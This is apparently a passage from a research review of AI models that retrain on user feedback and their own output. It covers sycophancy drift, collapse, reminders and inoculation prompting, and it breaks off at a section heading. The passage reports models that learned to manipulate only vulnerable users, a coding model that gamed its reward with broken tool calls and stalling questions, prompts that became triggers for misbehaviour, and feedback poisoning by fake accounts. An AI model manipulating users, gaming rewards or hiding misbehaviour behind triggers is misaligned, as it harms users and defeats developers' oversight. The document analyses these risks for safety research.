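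After five rounds, the self-trained Pythia had 2.13 times the perplexity of its control on real text, and for Gemma the ratio was 1.46. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features much as a transcoder does. An autoencoder fitted to the original model described each later model less accurately. In Gemma, the mismatch was small in an early layer and large in a late one. Refitting the autoencoder removed most of the mismatch. But in Pythia, information that a single feature had captured was spread over many, though all the features together still contained it. Gemma showed no such lasting effect.

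The study doesn't measure values, and each model went through the five rounds only once. Its findings matter for values mainly because some proposed safeguards rely on internal features. One such safeguard, a penalty that preserved refusals in three small chat models, held selected features close to their starting activity. If a loop changes how the model represents things, a fixed set of features may gradually stop tracking the behaviour it was chosen to protect. Developers could refit the features, but they would then need to check that the new ones still corresponded to refusals. Gupte and colleagues didn't test this kind of safeguard, and the penalty itself might prevent some of the change.

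### What a selector does to a shrinking model

Users' selections determine which outputs disappear as the model loses variety. In the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analyse, only the best-liked outputs survive if users' tastes stay fixed. Even answers that users liked almost as much disappear, while those tied for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another.

When users choose among many candidates, one round of picking works like reinforcement learning with β = 1. If flattering answers earn slightly more reward than plain ones, their odds therefore grow by the same factor every round. Suppose 10% of the health assistant's answers flatter the user, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the factor is 1.5. That corresponds to a mild preference: shown one answer of each kind, users would pick the flattering one 60% of the time. After ten rounds,

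odds = (1/9) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.4

so about 86.5% of answers are flattering. The rise is slow at first, with 14% after one round and 20% after two. It is fastest around the halfway point, where the answers are most mixed, and slows down as plain answers run out.

The constant factor depends on having many candidates. If users chose between only two answers each time, with the same 60% preference, flattery would reach about 43% after ten rounds, though it would still approach 100% eventually.

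The experiments accompanying the proof used simple synthetic data and small pictures, not chat. In one, the researchers rewarded pictures that a classifier could label with confidence, regardless of what they showed. The generator at first produced ten kinds of object in roughly equal numbers, but the proportions grew steadily more unequal because some kinds were easier to recognise than others. A judge that rewards confident writing can favour risky answers in the same way.

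Accumulating data protects less against consistent user bias than against random error. Random errors partly cancel out, but users who dislike warnings push the model the same way every round. If that push moves each new batch one point from the current model, the total shift in the regression model after ten rounds is about two points with accumulation and nine with replacement. After 100 rounds, it is about four points with accumulation and 99 with replacement. The drift with accumulation is slow but has no upper limit, because the original data become an ever smaller share of the whole.

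A fixed share of original answers, which nobody has filtered by preference, does set a limit. Ferbach and colleagues prove one for cases where users' picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, with K the number of candidates in each choice. That means less than a quarter if users choose among four. The flattery example shows how much the share matters:

| Original answers in each round | Flattering answers in the long run |
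|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 16% |

In Shumailov's experiment, keeping 10% of the original data prevented most of the damage from collapse. In this example, the same share leaves flattery at more than seven times its starting level. A developer who keeps just enough original data for the writing to stay varied and fluent may conclude that the loop is stable while the model's values are still changing.

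Deliberate manipulation makes this worse. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated attackers who interfered with the choice of training samples. Mixing in real data pulled the generator back towards the original distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack.

### When models share their data

All of this treats the model as isolated. A company might instead pool data from several assistants, or train one on text that another wrote. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train on mixtures of real data, their own output and each other's output, some of which people have selected. With enough real data in every round, both models stabilise. But using more human-selected data for one model can leave it less aligned with its own users, which doesn't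 happen in the isolated case.

This can happen in two ways. The data may include samples selected by the other model's users, who want something different. Or the selection may push the first model in a helpful direction, which changes the second model. The second model's output then pushes the first one back further than it had moved.

The researchers illustrate the second possibility with a small numerical example of a text model and an image model. The example's weakness is that, by its own numbers, deviations in one direction would grow by a factor of about 1.6 with each exchange between the models, so repeated training would move the models away from the balance point the calculation describes. This doesn't refute the general theorem, which assumes that the models converge.

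Their image experiment is better evidence. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Half of each round's data was real and half was selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected pictures to the first model's 8,000. This made the first model's pictures more appealing to its own users when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but less appealing in a setting with a larger share. The second result is partly unsurprising, since the extra pictures in that setting reflected more of the other group's taste.

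A test with two small language models did not reproduce the reversal. One summarised long articles, the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other's task. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed. The effect therefore seems to occur only when models work in the same domain and their users have conflicting preferences. A health assistant and a companion chatbot might meet both conditions. If the companion's users reward reassurance about symptoms and both models train on the pooled conversations, more feedback could make the health assistant less careful, even if its own patients value warnings.

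### How collapse can starve a bad trait

The loss of variety also limits harmful change, because under the spread rule, users' preferences can't make a model more flattering once all its answers are equally flattering. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* considers a similar possibility, that collapse might remove biases along with other information that has little grounding in the world.

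The standard remedy, adding the original model's answers, restrains a loop if those answers go straight into the training data regardless of anyone's preferences. If they are only added to the candidates, they give the selector more to choose from. In one of the gambling and insecure-code runs, adding them this way made a trait that had stopped changing start to change again.

Chance is equally likely to remove good and bad traits only when user feedback doesn't favour either. In a loop with 100 answers a round, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers eventually disappears in 99% of runs if there is no selection. If users like it enough to raise its odds by half each round, as in the flattery example, it disappears in only about 42%. If they dislike it, it is almost certain to disappear, and does so sooner. Collapse can therefore rid a model of a rare bad habit that users don't like, but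 it is much less likely to remove one that they enjoy. In a loop trained on feedback from impatient patients, the rare kidney warning is more likely to disappear than rare flattery.

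## What user feedback rewards

Whether a loop keeps the kidney warning depends largely on what users reward. Chat services have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some ask users to pick the better of two answers. But *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give such feedback at 1–3%. Those who do often hold extreme opinions, so their ratings may not represent other users' views.

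Conversations contain much more implicit feedback than explicit feedback. A user who corrects a mistake, rewords a question or asks for a shorter version shows dissatisfaction. Wang and colleagues used a dataset of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations that GPT-4 had checked for such signs. It labelled the user as dissatisfied in 12% of the conversations, satisfied in 5%, and neither in more than 80%.

DRIFT turns the complaints into training pairs. Given a conversation that includes the complaint and an instruction to improve, the model writes a new answer. DPO then trains it to prefer the new answer to the one the user disliked, and the updated model writes the new answers for the next round. Two rounds raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method, which trained the model to prefer answers that had satisfied users over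 its own answers, lowered the score to 37.9. Some of the satisfying answers came from older and weaker models, so this comparison doesn't prove that complaints are more useful for training than praise.

DRIFT labels the new answer as preferred without checking that it is better, so a new answer that gives only the dose would be labeled as preferred over the original, which included a kidney warning.

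### Learning from the next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that doesn't need a new answer. The model instead reconsiders its original answer in the light of what the user said next:

1. The model answers, and the training program records how probable each word was.
2. The user sends another message.
3. The program adds that message to the original prompt, with a note that it comes from the future and should guide the answer. It then computes how probable each word of the same answer would have been.
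4. Training makes the words that became more probable more likely in future, and the words that became less probable less likely.

The signal for each word is

signal = log P(word | conversation, next message) − log P(word | conversation)

Suppose the health assistant gave the first word of its warning a probability of 0.8. With "that was tedious" in the prompt, the probability falls to 0.2, so the signal is log(0.2/0.8), about −1.4. The probability of the words that state the dose rises from 0.90 to 0.95, a signal of about 0.05. The update therefore makes the warning much less likely and hardly affects how the assistant states the dose.

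In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative signals. In another, the user changes the subject to a multiplication problem, and the signals stay close to zero. Many irrelevant messages therefore have little effect on training, even without a separate filter.

The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations from the same source as DRIFT's. Qwen3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the model did not get worse on any of the main benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter version's win rate rose more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but the model lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding questions. An earlier team had selected these conversations because they contained feedback. When the researchers used a random sample of conversations instead,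 the 8B model's gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4.

The method also adapted quickly to individual simulated users. For one who wanted short, casual answers, the model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. In another test, the researchers reversed a user's preference after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted to the new one. That is useful if someone has changed their mind, but it also shows how easily a few hundred messages can undo what the model has learned. These tests concerned style, and none of the main benchmarks measures sycophancy or safety.

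The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the unstated reward of whichever user is in the conversation. In the health example, that user is impatient and doesn't know about the risk to his kidneys.

### Users who mean to mislead

The researchers warn that their method can't by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones. Users could reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers over many conversations and gradually steer the model towards them. The near-zero signals for irrelevant messages don't prevent this, because an attacker's messages would be relevant. Someone who wanted the health assistant to stop giving warnings could complain about them in the same words as an honest patient.

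Explicit ratings are open to the same attack, and because few users give them, an attacker needs fewer fake accounts. If an assistant has a million users and 2% of them rate one answer each, the company collects 20,000 ratings. An attacker with 5,000 fake accounts could add one rating from each and supply a fifth of the total. The damage reaches every user if the model trains on everyone's feedback together, whereas attackers would mostly spoil their own assistants if each user's feedback trained only a personal copy.

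### What honest users can't see

Honest users can also push a model away from its intended behaviour, because they react to what they notice while reading. Suppose 1,000 patients get the kidney warning and react in the proportions GPT-4 found, with 120 complaining and 50 showing satisfaction. The feedback is negative overall, even though the warning may have saved three of the patients from kidney damage. Those three won't mention this benefit because they will never know about it.

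A model can also learn to treat some users differently from others. In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by a judge model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

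This happens because training rewards each conversation separately. If manipulation wins approval from 2% of users and complaints from the rest, the model gets the most reward by manipulating only the 2%. Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because a sample of 100 random users has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable ones, and one or two bad answers could be mistaken for noise. Developers would need test questions that read as if vulnerable users had written them.

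### When agreeing earns more

Shapira and colleagues derive an exact condition for preference training to increase sycophancy. Consider a user who states something false. Some of the model's possible answers agree, and the others correct the mistake. In the idealised case where training reaches its optimum,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(reward/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(reward/β) over correcting answers)

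Here β is the penalty strength, as in DPO, so a smaller β means stronger training. Sycophancy rises if the ratio of the two averages is above 1.

Suppose a patient claims that ibuprofen is safe with his blood-pressure drug, and the assistant agrees in 20% of its answers. If answers that agree earn a reward of 0.6, answers that correct him earn 0.5, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e, about 2.7, and the assistant then agrees about 40% of the time.

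Sycophancy can rise even if agreeing answers get a lower average reward. Suppose again that every correcting answer gets a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing answers get 0.4, but the tenth is especially charming and gets 1.0, so the average for agreeing answers is 0.46. One gentle round of training, with β = 1, lowers the rate of agreement slightly, from 20% to 19.7%. If the loop repeats that round with the same rewards and resets its reference model each time, the rate reaches 31% after five rounds and 79% after ten, because the charming answers gradually replace the others. A developer who tested only after the first round would conclude that the loop was making the model more honest.

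A reward model that closely fits people's comparisons of answers favours agreement on average if the mean log-odds that people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one are above zero. How strongly people prefer an answer therefore matters as well as how often. If ten kinds of comparison are equally common, and people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine of them but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the mean is slightly negative and the reward favours correction.

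Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person may share a misconception in the question. They haven't tested this, but in a training loop that uses user feedback, the person who asks nearly always does the rating.

One study tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

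### Where the habit of agreeing comes from

Some sycophancy exists before any feedback, so user feedback can't be its only source. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, including base models, versions taken after SFT and after DPO, and released versions. They used multiple-choice questions so they could read the probability of each option directly.

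Every base model already favoured an option that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and did so more strongly when that person was a professor than when they were a stranger who was usually wrong. Models mostly began giving in to users' objections later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models usually kept their correct answers, but the released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

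Preference training didn't always make models more likely to give in to users. Tülu 3 models gave in most often right after SFT and less often after DPO, while OLMo 2 models gave in more often after every stage. When the user named a different answer instead of just objecting, most of the released models gave up their firmest answers almost as readily as their weakest.

This could do more damage in a self-training loop than in a chat, because DRIFT and the user-interactions method both train on how the model responds after seeing the objection. If a patient wrongly insists that the two drugs don't interact and the assistant gives in, the loop trains it to give the wrong answer from the start. Nobody has measured how often this would happen. Yao and colleagues mostly tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first.

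They also found a problem with the common practice of measuring sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer. Training after the base stage made the models much more confident, so they changed their answers less often even when a suggestion shifted the probabilities just as far. By that measure, a training loop that only made a model more confident, including in its mistakes, could seem to make it more independent.

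*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for pressure to agree in three places, starting with human preference data. It graded how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how many percentage points more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
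|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is legitimate because the user was right. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the closest to a feedback loop because people vote on answers to their own questions. There, the preference was strongest when the user's moral claim was invalid. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers played the part of users, and in Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compared answers for a study of diverse values. The contrast fits the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

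The second source was the instructions given to judge models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had a model write a grading guide for each. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with these guides, and separately with guides that stressed the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the admirable values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values.

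That gap is small, but it had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions, so rewarding a kind manner doesn't always produce sycophancy. Still, replacing users with a judge model wouldn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree.

The last source was personalisation, which changes the prompt, not the weights. Adding a paragraph about the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 models. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A paragraph about somebody else had little effect. The test used synthetic users and deliberately difficult questions, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice. But if a model were trained on its own answers from personalised chats, some of those answers would be too agreeable before any user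 reacted to them. The same profiles could also help a model work out which users are easiest to manipulate.

### What happened when companies used ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

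User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. It had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. The user trial was a poor check on the ratings because both measured whether people liked the answers.

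OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. User feedback was among the signals the company was monitoring, so users may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, has gone much further towards a self-training loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor gives users new versions of its coding model, Composer, and combines their responses into a reward for further training. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, Cursor releases a new version every five hours. The summary also reports that users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

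The model also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken tool calls, which are faulty commands to other software, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Putting off edits makes sense if the reward depends on what users do with them, since an edit the model never makes can't lower its reward. A health assistant could similarly avoid complaints by answering every difficult question with another question.

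Cursor's system shows that a company can run frequent updates on live feedback and get measurable improvements. Cursor turns users' responses into a reward, whereas the model in the health example writes corrected answers. The published figures also concern coding, where failures such as broken tool calls are easy to detect. Even a fault as conspicuous as GPT-4o's flattery took about two days to confirm, and at Cursor's pace, a model would be updated nine more times in that period.

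### When users' tastes change too

Users may also come to like whatever the model gives them. Wei and colleagues cite research in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the subject they were writing about. In their model of the loop, users' tastes change after each round by the rule

new taste = (1 − a) × old taste + a × average features of the model's latest output

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly tastes change. Ratings can then rise while the assistant becomes less safe, so user satisfaction can't reveal this kind of drift. Test questions that the developers wrote before release still can.

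Wei and colleagues tested the idea on an image generator that produced ten kinds of object in roughly equal numbers. When the simulated users started out preferring aeroplanes and the generator trained only on their picks, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of its output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate the output when the users started out preferring them.

The experiment hardly tests changing tastes, though. The researchers set a to 0.01, so the original taste still had about 82% of its weight after 20 rounds. Users who always liked aeroplanes would probably have produced much the same result.

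The mix of outside data used to stabilize such a loop can matter more than the amount. The researchers wanted each of four kinds of object to make up at least 8% of the output, although the users started out preferring aeroplanes. When half of each training batch consisted of real images spread evenly over all ten kinds, each of the four made up only 5.9% to 7.7%. When only a third was real but the researchers chose the mix to protect those four, each made up 8.4% to 11.3%. By the same reasoning, a health company might protect rare warnings with a fairly small set of fixed examples if it deliberately included many such warnings.

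### What users get right

Users also catch real mistakes, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The two methods that learn from conversations used such feedback to improve scores on general benchmarks, without anyone writing example answers. A developer who ignored feedback would miss these improvements and might never learn that the assistant's warnings were too long.

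The developers want some drift. If doctors complain that a warning is out of date and someone confirms that they are right, the assistant should update the warning for all users.

Patients can judge tone and clarity better than they can judge medical content, so a company could let its assistant learn tone and format from users and leave the content to people with the relevant knowledge.

The two are hard to separate because one complaint, such as "that was tedious", can be about both. The user-interactions method can't be relied on to separate them, because it lowers the probability of any words the model would avoid after seeing the complaint, whether or not the patient needed them.

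## What reminders can and cannot do

A complaint such as "that was tedious" can lead a model to drop a warning that it only needed to shorten. A reminder might prevent this by telling the model what it has to keep, and optimists count on reminders to help keep a self-training loop on course. Suppose the health assistant's developers choose the reminder "be honest even when the user dislikes it". They could put it in three places:

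- in the conversation, where the model reads it before answering a patient;
- in the prompt that the model reads while it writes training examples;
- inside the training examples themselves.

A reminder in a conversation can change the model's answer but not its weights. When the model writes training data, the reminder changes the answers it writes, and training on those answers changes the weights. If the reminder is kept in the training examples, the model learns how to answer when the reminder is present, and may behave differently when it's absent.

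### In the conversation

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had models play customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in conversations with a shop's or an airline's assistant. At each turn, they measured the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and the same conversation to go on. They describe drift with the equation

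next drift = current drift + systematic change + noise − effect of reminders

If the systematic change turns negative once drift is large, drift settles at a level. In the simple model used for errors earlier, where k is the share of an error that survives and e is the fresh error, that level is

level = (e − d) / (1 − k)

where d is the average amount that reminders remove per turn. With k at 0.8 and e at 1, drift settles at 5, and reminders that remove 0.4 per turn lower the level to 3. But if k is 1 or more, there is no level to lower, and such weak reminders only slow the growth.

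The researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 7.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.5% for Qwen2 7B and 11.8% for Llama 3.1 70B. A judge model's scores for how well the customers kept to their role and goal rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Drift stayed within a fairly narrow range even without reminders.

The paper estimates the level by fitting a line that uses the current divergence to predict its change at each turn. With reminders, the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. The paper nevertheless describes the shift as consistently downward. These levels are well above the averages in the customer conversations and match the scale of a separate rewriting task.

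The fitted lines are also weak evidence that something counteracts drift. If divergence only varied randomly around a fixed average, a turn with high divergence would usually come before one with lower divergence, and the slope would be about −1. The slopes without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. It is safer to conclude that drift didn't keep growing over about ten turns.

The rewriting task is closer to the honesty reminder, because the user pushed against the instructions. The instructions required exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user asked for a chattier style and a personal anecdote. In the paper's sample conversation, the smaller Llama model wrote 170 words and then 160, when the limit was 130. After a reminder, it wrote 125.

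Reminders helped less in longer conversations where the model played a character. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation ran for 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models scored how strongly the student showed the symptoms, from 0 to 54. The researchers ran 200 conversations in each of six conditions, which varied the message and its timing.

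| Message to the model during the conversation | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average score, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 → 7.6 |
| Short reminder to stay in character | 22–27% | about 27 → 11 |
| Full character description again | 35–38% | about 26 → 13 |
| Instruction about the behaviour that had slipped | 87% | 26.6 → 18.9 |

None of the messages stopped the decline. The percentages also leave out the first part of the conversation, before any message could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the score fell 19.9 points without any message and 7.7 points with the specific instructions, which is about 61% less.

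The effect of a reminder wore off quickly, partly because each message stayed in the model's context for only one reply. Under the fixed schedule, the score fell by about half a point over stretches with a short reminder and by almost five points over stretches without one. The second figure includes the early decline, which exaggerates the contrast. Sending messages only when the score had fallen worked no better overall than sending them on a schedule.

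A separate model wrote the specific instructions. It saw the character description, the last four messages and a table comparing each symptom's current score with its starting score. The same 18 symptoms determined both the instructions and the final score, so some of the 87% may come from instructions that targeted exactly what was being scored. The targets also came from the student's first messages, so if the student was unconvincing at the start, the method would keep it that way. For the health assistant, an equivalent instruction would be "you left the kidney risk out of two of your last four answers", and writing it would require checking those answers first.

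Drift levelled off in one study and continued in the other, but these results may not conflict, because the studies measured different things. Dongre and colleagues compared each model with GPT-4.1, while Leins and colleagues compared each student with its own earlier behaviour. A shop's assistant also keeps asking about the order, which brings the customer back to the goal, whereas the friend never repeated the character description. Leins and colleagues suggest that this difference partly explains the results, but they didn't test it.

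Both results could fit the same equation. If k were 0.95, drift would take about 45 turns to get nine-tenths of the way to the level where it settles, so it would still be growing after 28. Drift that levels off isn't necessarily reassuring, either. The symptom score can't go below zero, so it must stop falling eventually, perhaps only when nothing is left of the character.

In both studies, the weights stayed the same and every conversation started afresh. Reminders may have less effect once training has built a habit into the weights. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Gemma 2B, a small chat model, on maths exchanges in which the user was always right and the model praised the user's solution. The model then also agreed with wrong solutions. The researchers tried seven reminders that the user might be mistaken, and even the best reduced this agreement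 only slightly. Likewise, telling memory agents to judge independently had restored only part of their lost caution.

### While the model writes its training data

A reminder can affect the weights if the model reads it while writing the training data and a program deletes it before training. For example, a patient might insist that ibuprofen is safe with his blood-pressure drug. The model reads the reminder and his message, then writes a reply that corrects him. The program deletes the reminder and trains the model on his message and the reply. The next model is more likely to correct such a patient without a reminder.

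Askell and colleagues introduced this method, called context distillation, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Its loss is

loss = KL( P(answer | reminder, question) ‖ P_new(answer | question) )

The first set of probabilities comes from a model that sees the reminder, and the second from the model being trained, which doesn't. The loss reaches zero when the two match. Supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled with the reminder approximates this objective.

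A prompt takes up part of the limited text that a model can process at once. Training on the prompt's own text doesn't solve this problem, because it teaches the model to predict text like the prompt, not to answer as it would if given the prompt.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a way to train a prompt's effect into a model. The researchers put a prompt meant to encourage helpful, harmless and honest answers before each text in a large collection, half of it ordinary training text and half questions and top-rated answers from the website StackExchange. They recorded the 50 most probable next words that a 52-billion-parameter model gave at each position, along with their probabilities, and then trained models of several sizes to match those probabilities without the prompt.

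*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) mentions work by Choi and colleagues in which a model also learned to write the inputs for distillation. A self-training loop could therefore produce both the questions and the answers itself, with the reminder as the only fixed text.

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) identifies two limits: the trained model can't do better than the original model with the prompt, and its answers may become less varied. Under the first limit, if the reminder makes 94% of the health assistant's answers honest, one round of distillation can't achieve more than 94%. A loop could raise that limit by giving the updated model the reminder again and distilling its new answers. Askell and colleagues suggested such repetition for future work and compared it to giving a model a "long-term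 memory or pseudo-identity".

Users' complaints can enter the weights in the same way. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method in which the model reconsiders its answer after reading the user's next message. This is in effect context distillation with that message as the context.

A reminder added when the model reconsiders its answer could counteract the complaint, though nobody appears to have tried this. In the earlier example, the complaint alone gave the first word of the warning a training signal of about −1.4. If the model also read the reminder and the word's probability fell only from 0.8 to 0.7, the signal would be log(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13, so the pressure to drop the warning would be about a tenth as strong.

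### Inside the training examples

If the program leaves the reminder in the examples, training makes the model more honest when it sees the reminder, but may improve its honesty much less when the reminder is absent.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed how strong this effect can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and it began to answer ordinary questions the same way. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" at the top of every example. Without that instruction at test time, the new model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals.

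Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The instruction then lowers the SFT loss for that word from 4.6 to 0.1, so training has little left to change.

Both papers use the effect to keep models from learning bad habits. Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on code that passed one visible test and would fail on other inputs. When every training prompt asked for that kind of code, the model wrote more correct programs under normal prompts than it had before training. In the maths experiment, telling the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced the sycophancy it learned, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. The method also seemed to weaken with longer training in two of the four settings.

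The same mechanism could stop a model from learning a good habit. If every honest example comes with "be honest even when the user dislikes it", the reminder already accounts for the honesty, and training may do less to make the model honest in general. This is an inference, because the researchers mostly applied the method to unwanted traits. But the method also suppressed writing in Spanish and in capital letters, which are neither good nor bad.

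In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, instructions that brought out a behaviour more strongly before training were better at stopping the model from learning it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. This creates a trade-off for developers, because a reminder that works very well in conversation may be one of the worst to leave in the training examples.

A prompt can also become a trigger for bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a line in every example describing it as a malicious, evil assistant. In ordinary tests without a system prompt, the model behaved much better than one trained without that line. But it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when a test prompt described it as "a truthful assistant". The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one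 trained on secure code.

In a self-training loop, this could happen if flattering answers entered the training data with the honesty reminder still attached. The reminder might then become a signal to flatter. The risk seems lower when a model learns from its own answers. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for false answers. When they tested it on unrelated questions with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if another model had written them. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but didn't help Qwen3-32B.

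Later work suggests that such triggers are hard to list in advance. According to *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompt often still brought out the bad behaviour when it was negated or its key term was replaced with a synonym. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought out the behaviour more strongly when the internal state they produced in the model was closer to the one produced by the training prompt. Developers who test only with the exact reminder could miss many of these triggers.

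### How a reminder can lose its force

Leaving a reminder in ordinary examples can also teach the model to ignore it. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on school maths problems, with or without its standard safety prompt. They then sent it 400 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that produced an answer with the highest harm rating.

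| Training | Tested without the safety prompt | Tested with the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Maths without the safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Maths with the safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

Maths training made the model less safe in every case. The prompt still worked well if the model hadn't seen it during that training, but if it had, adding the prompt at test time made the model more dangerous. A stronger template, with reminders before and after the user's question, had the same problem. The model gave harmful answers 21.50% of the time when the template appeared in both training and testing, compared with 0.17% when it appeared only in testing.

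This is probably because the maths examples never required a refusal. The model saw the safety prompt thousands of times, always followed by a helpful answer, and may have learned to answer helpfully whenever the prompt appears. Most conversations with a health assistant are similarly routine. If every training example includes the honesty reminder, the model will mostly see it when honesty and pleasing the user don't conflict, and could stop responding to the reminder when they do.

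Lyu and colleagues recommend training without the safety prompt and adding it when the model is in use. With this method, the model scored 30.0% on maths problems instead of 33.4%. Their experiments cover one round of training on ordinary tasks, not repeated training on answers that the model wrote with the reminder in its prompt.

There are two other ways to keep the behaviour from depending on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues describe a method called recontextualization, in which a model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. The health assistant would write its answers under the prompt "be honest even when the user dislikes it" and then train on them under a prompt that permits flattery. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests training the model to answer the same way with or without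 the earlier training prompt.

### What happens by round ten

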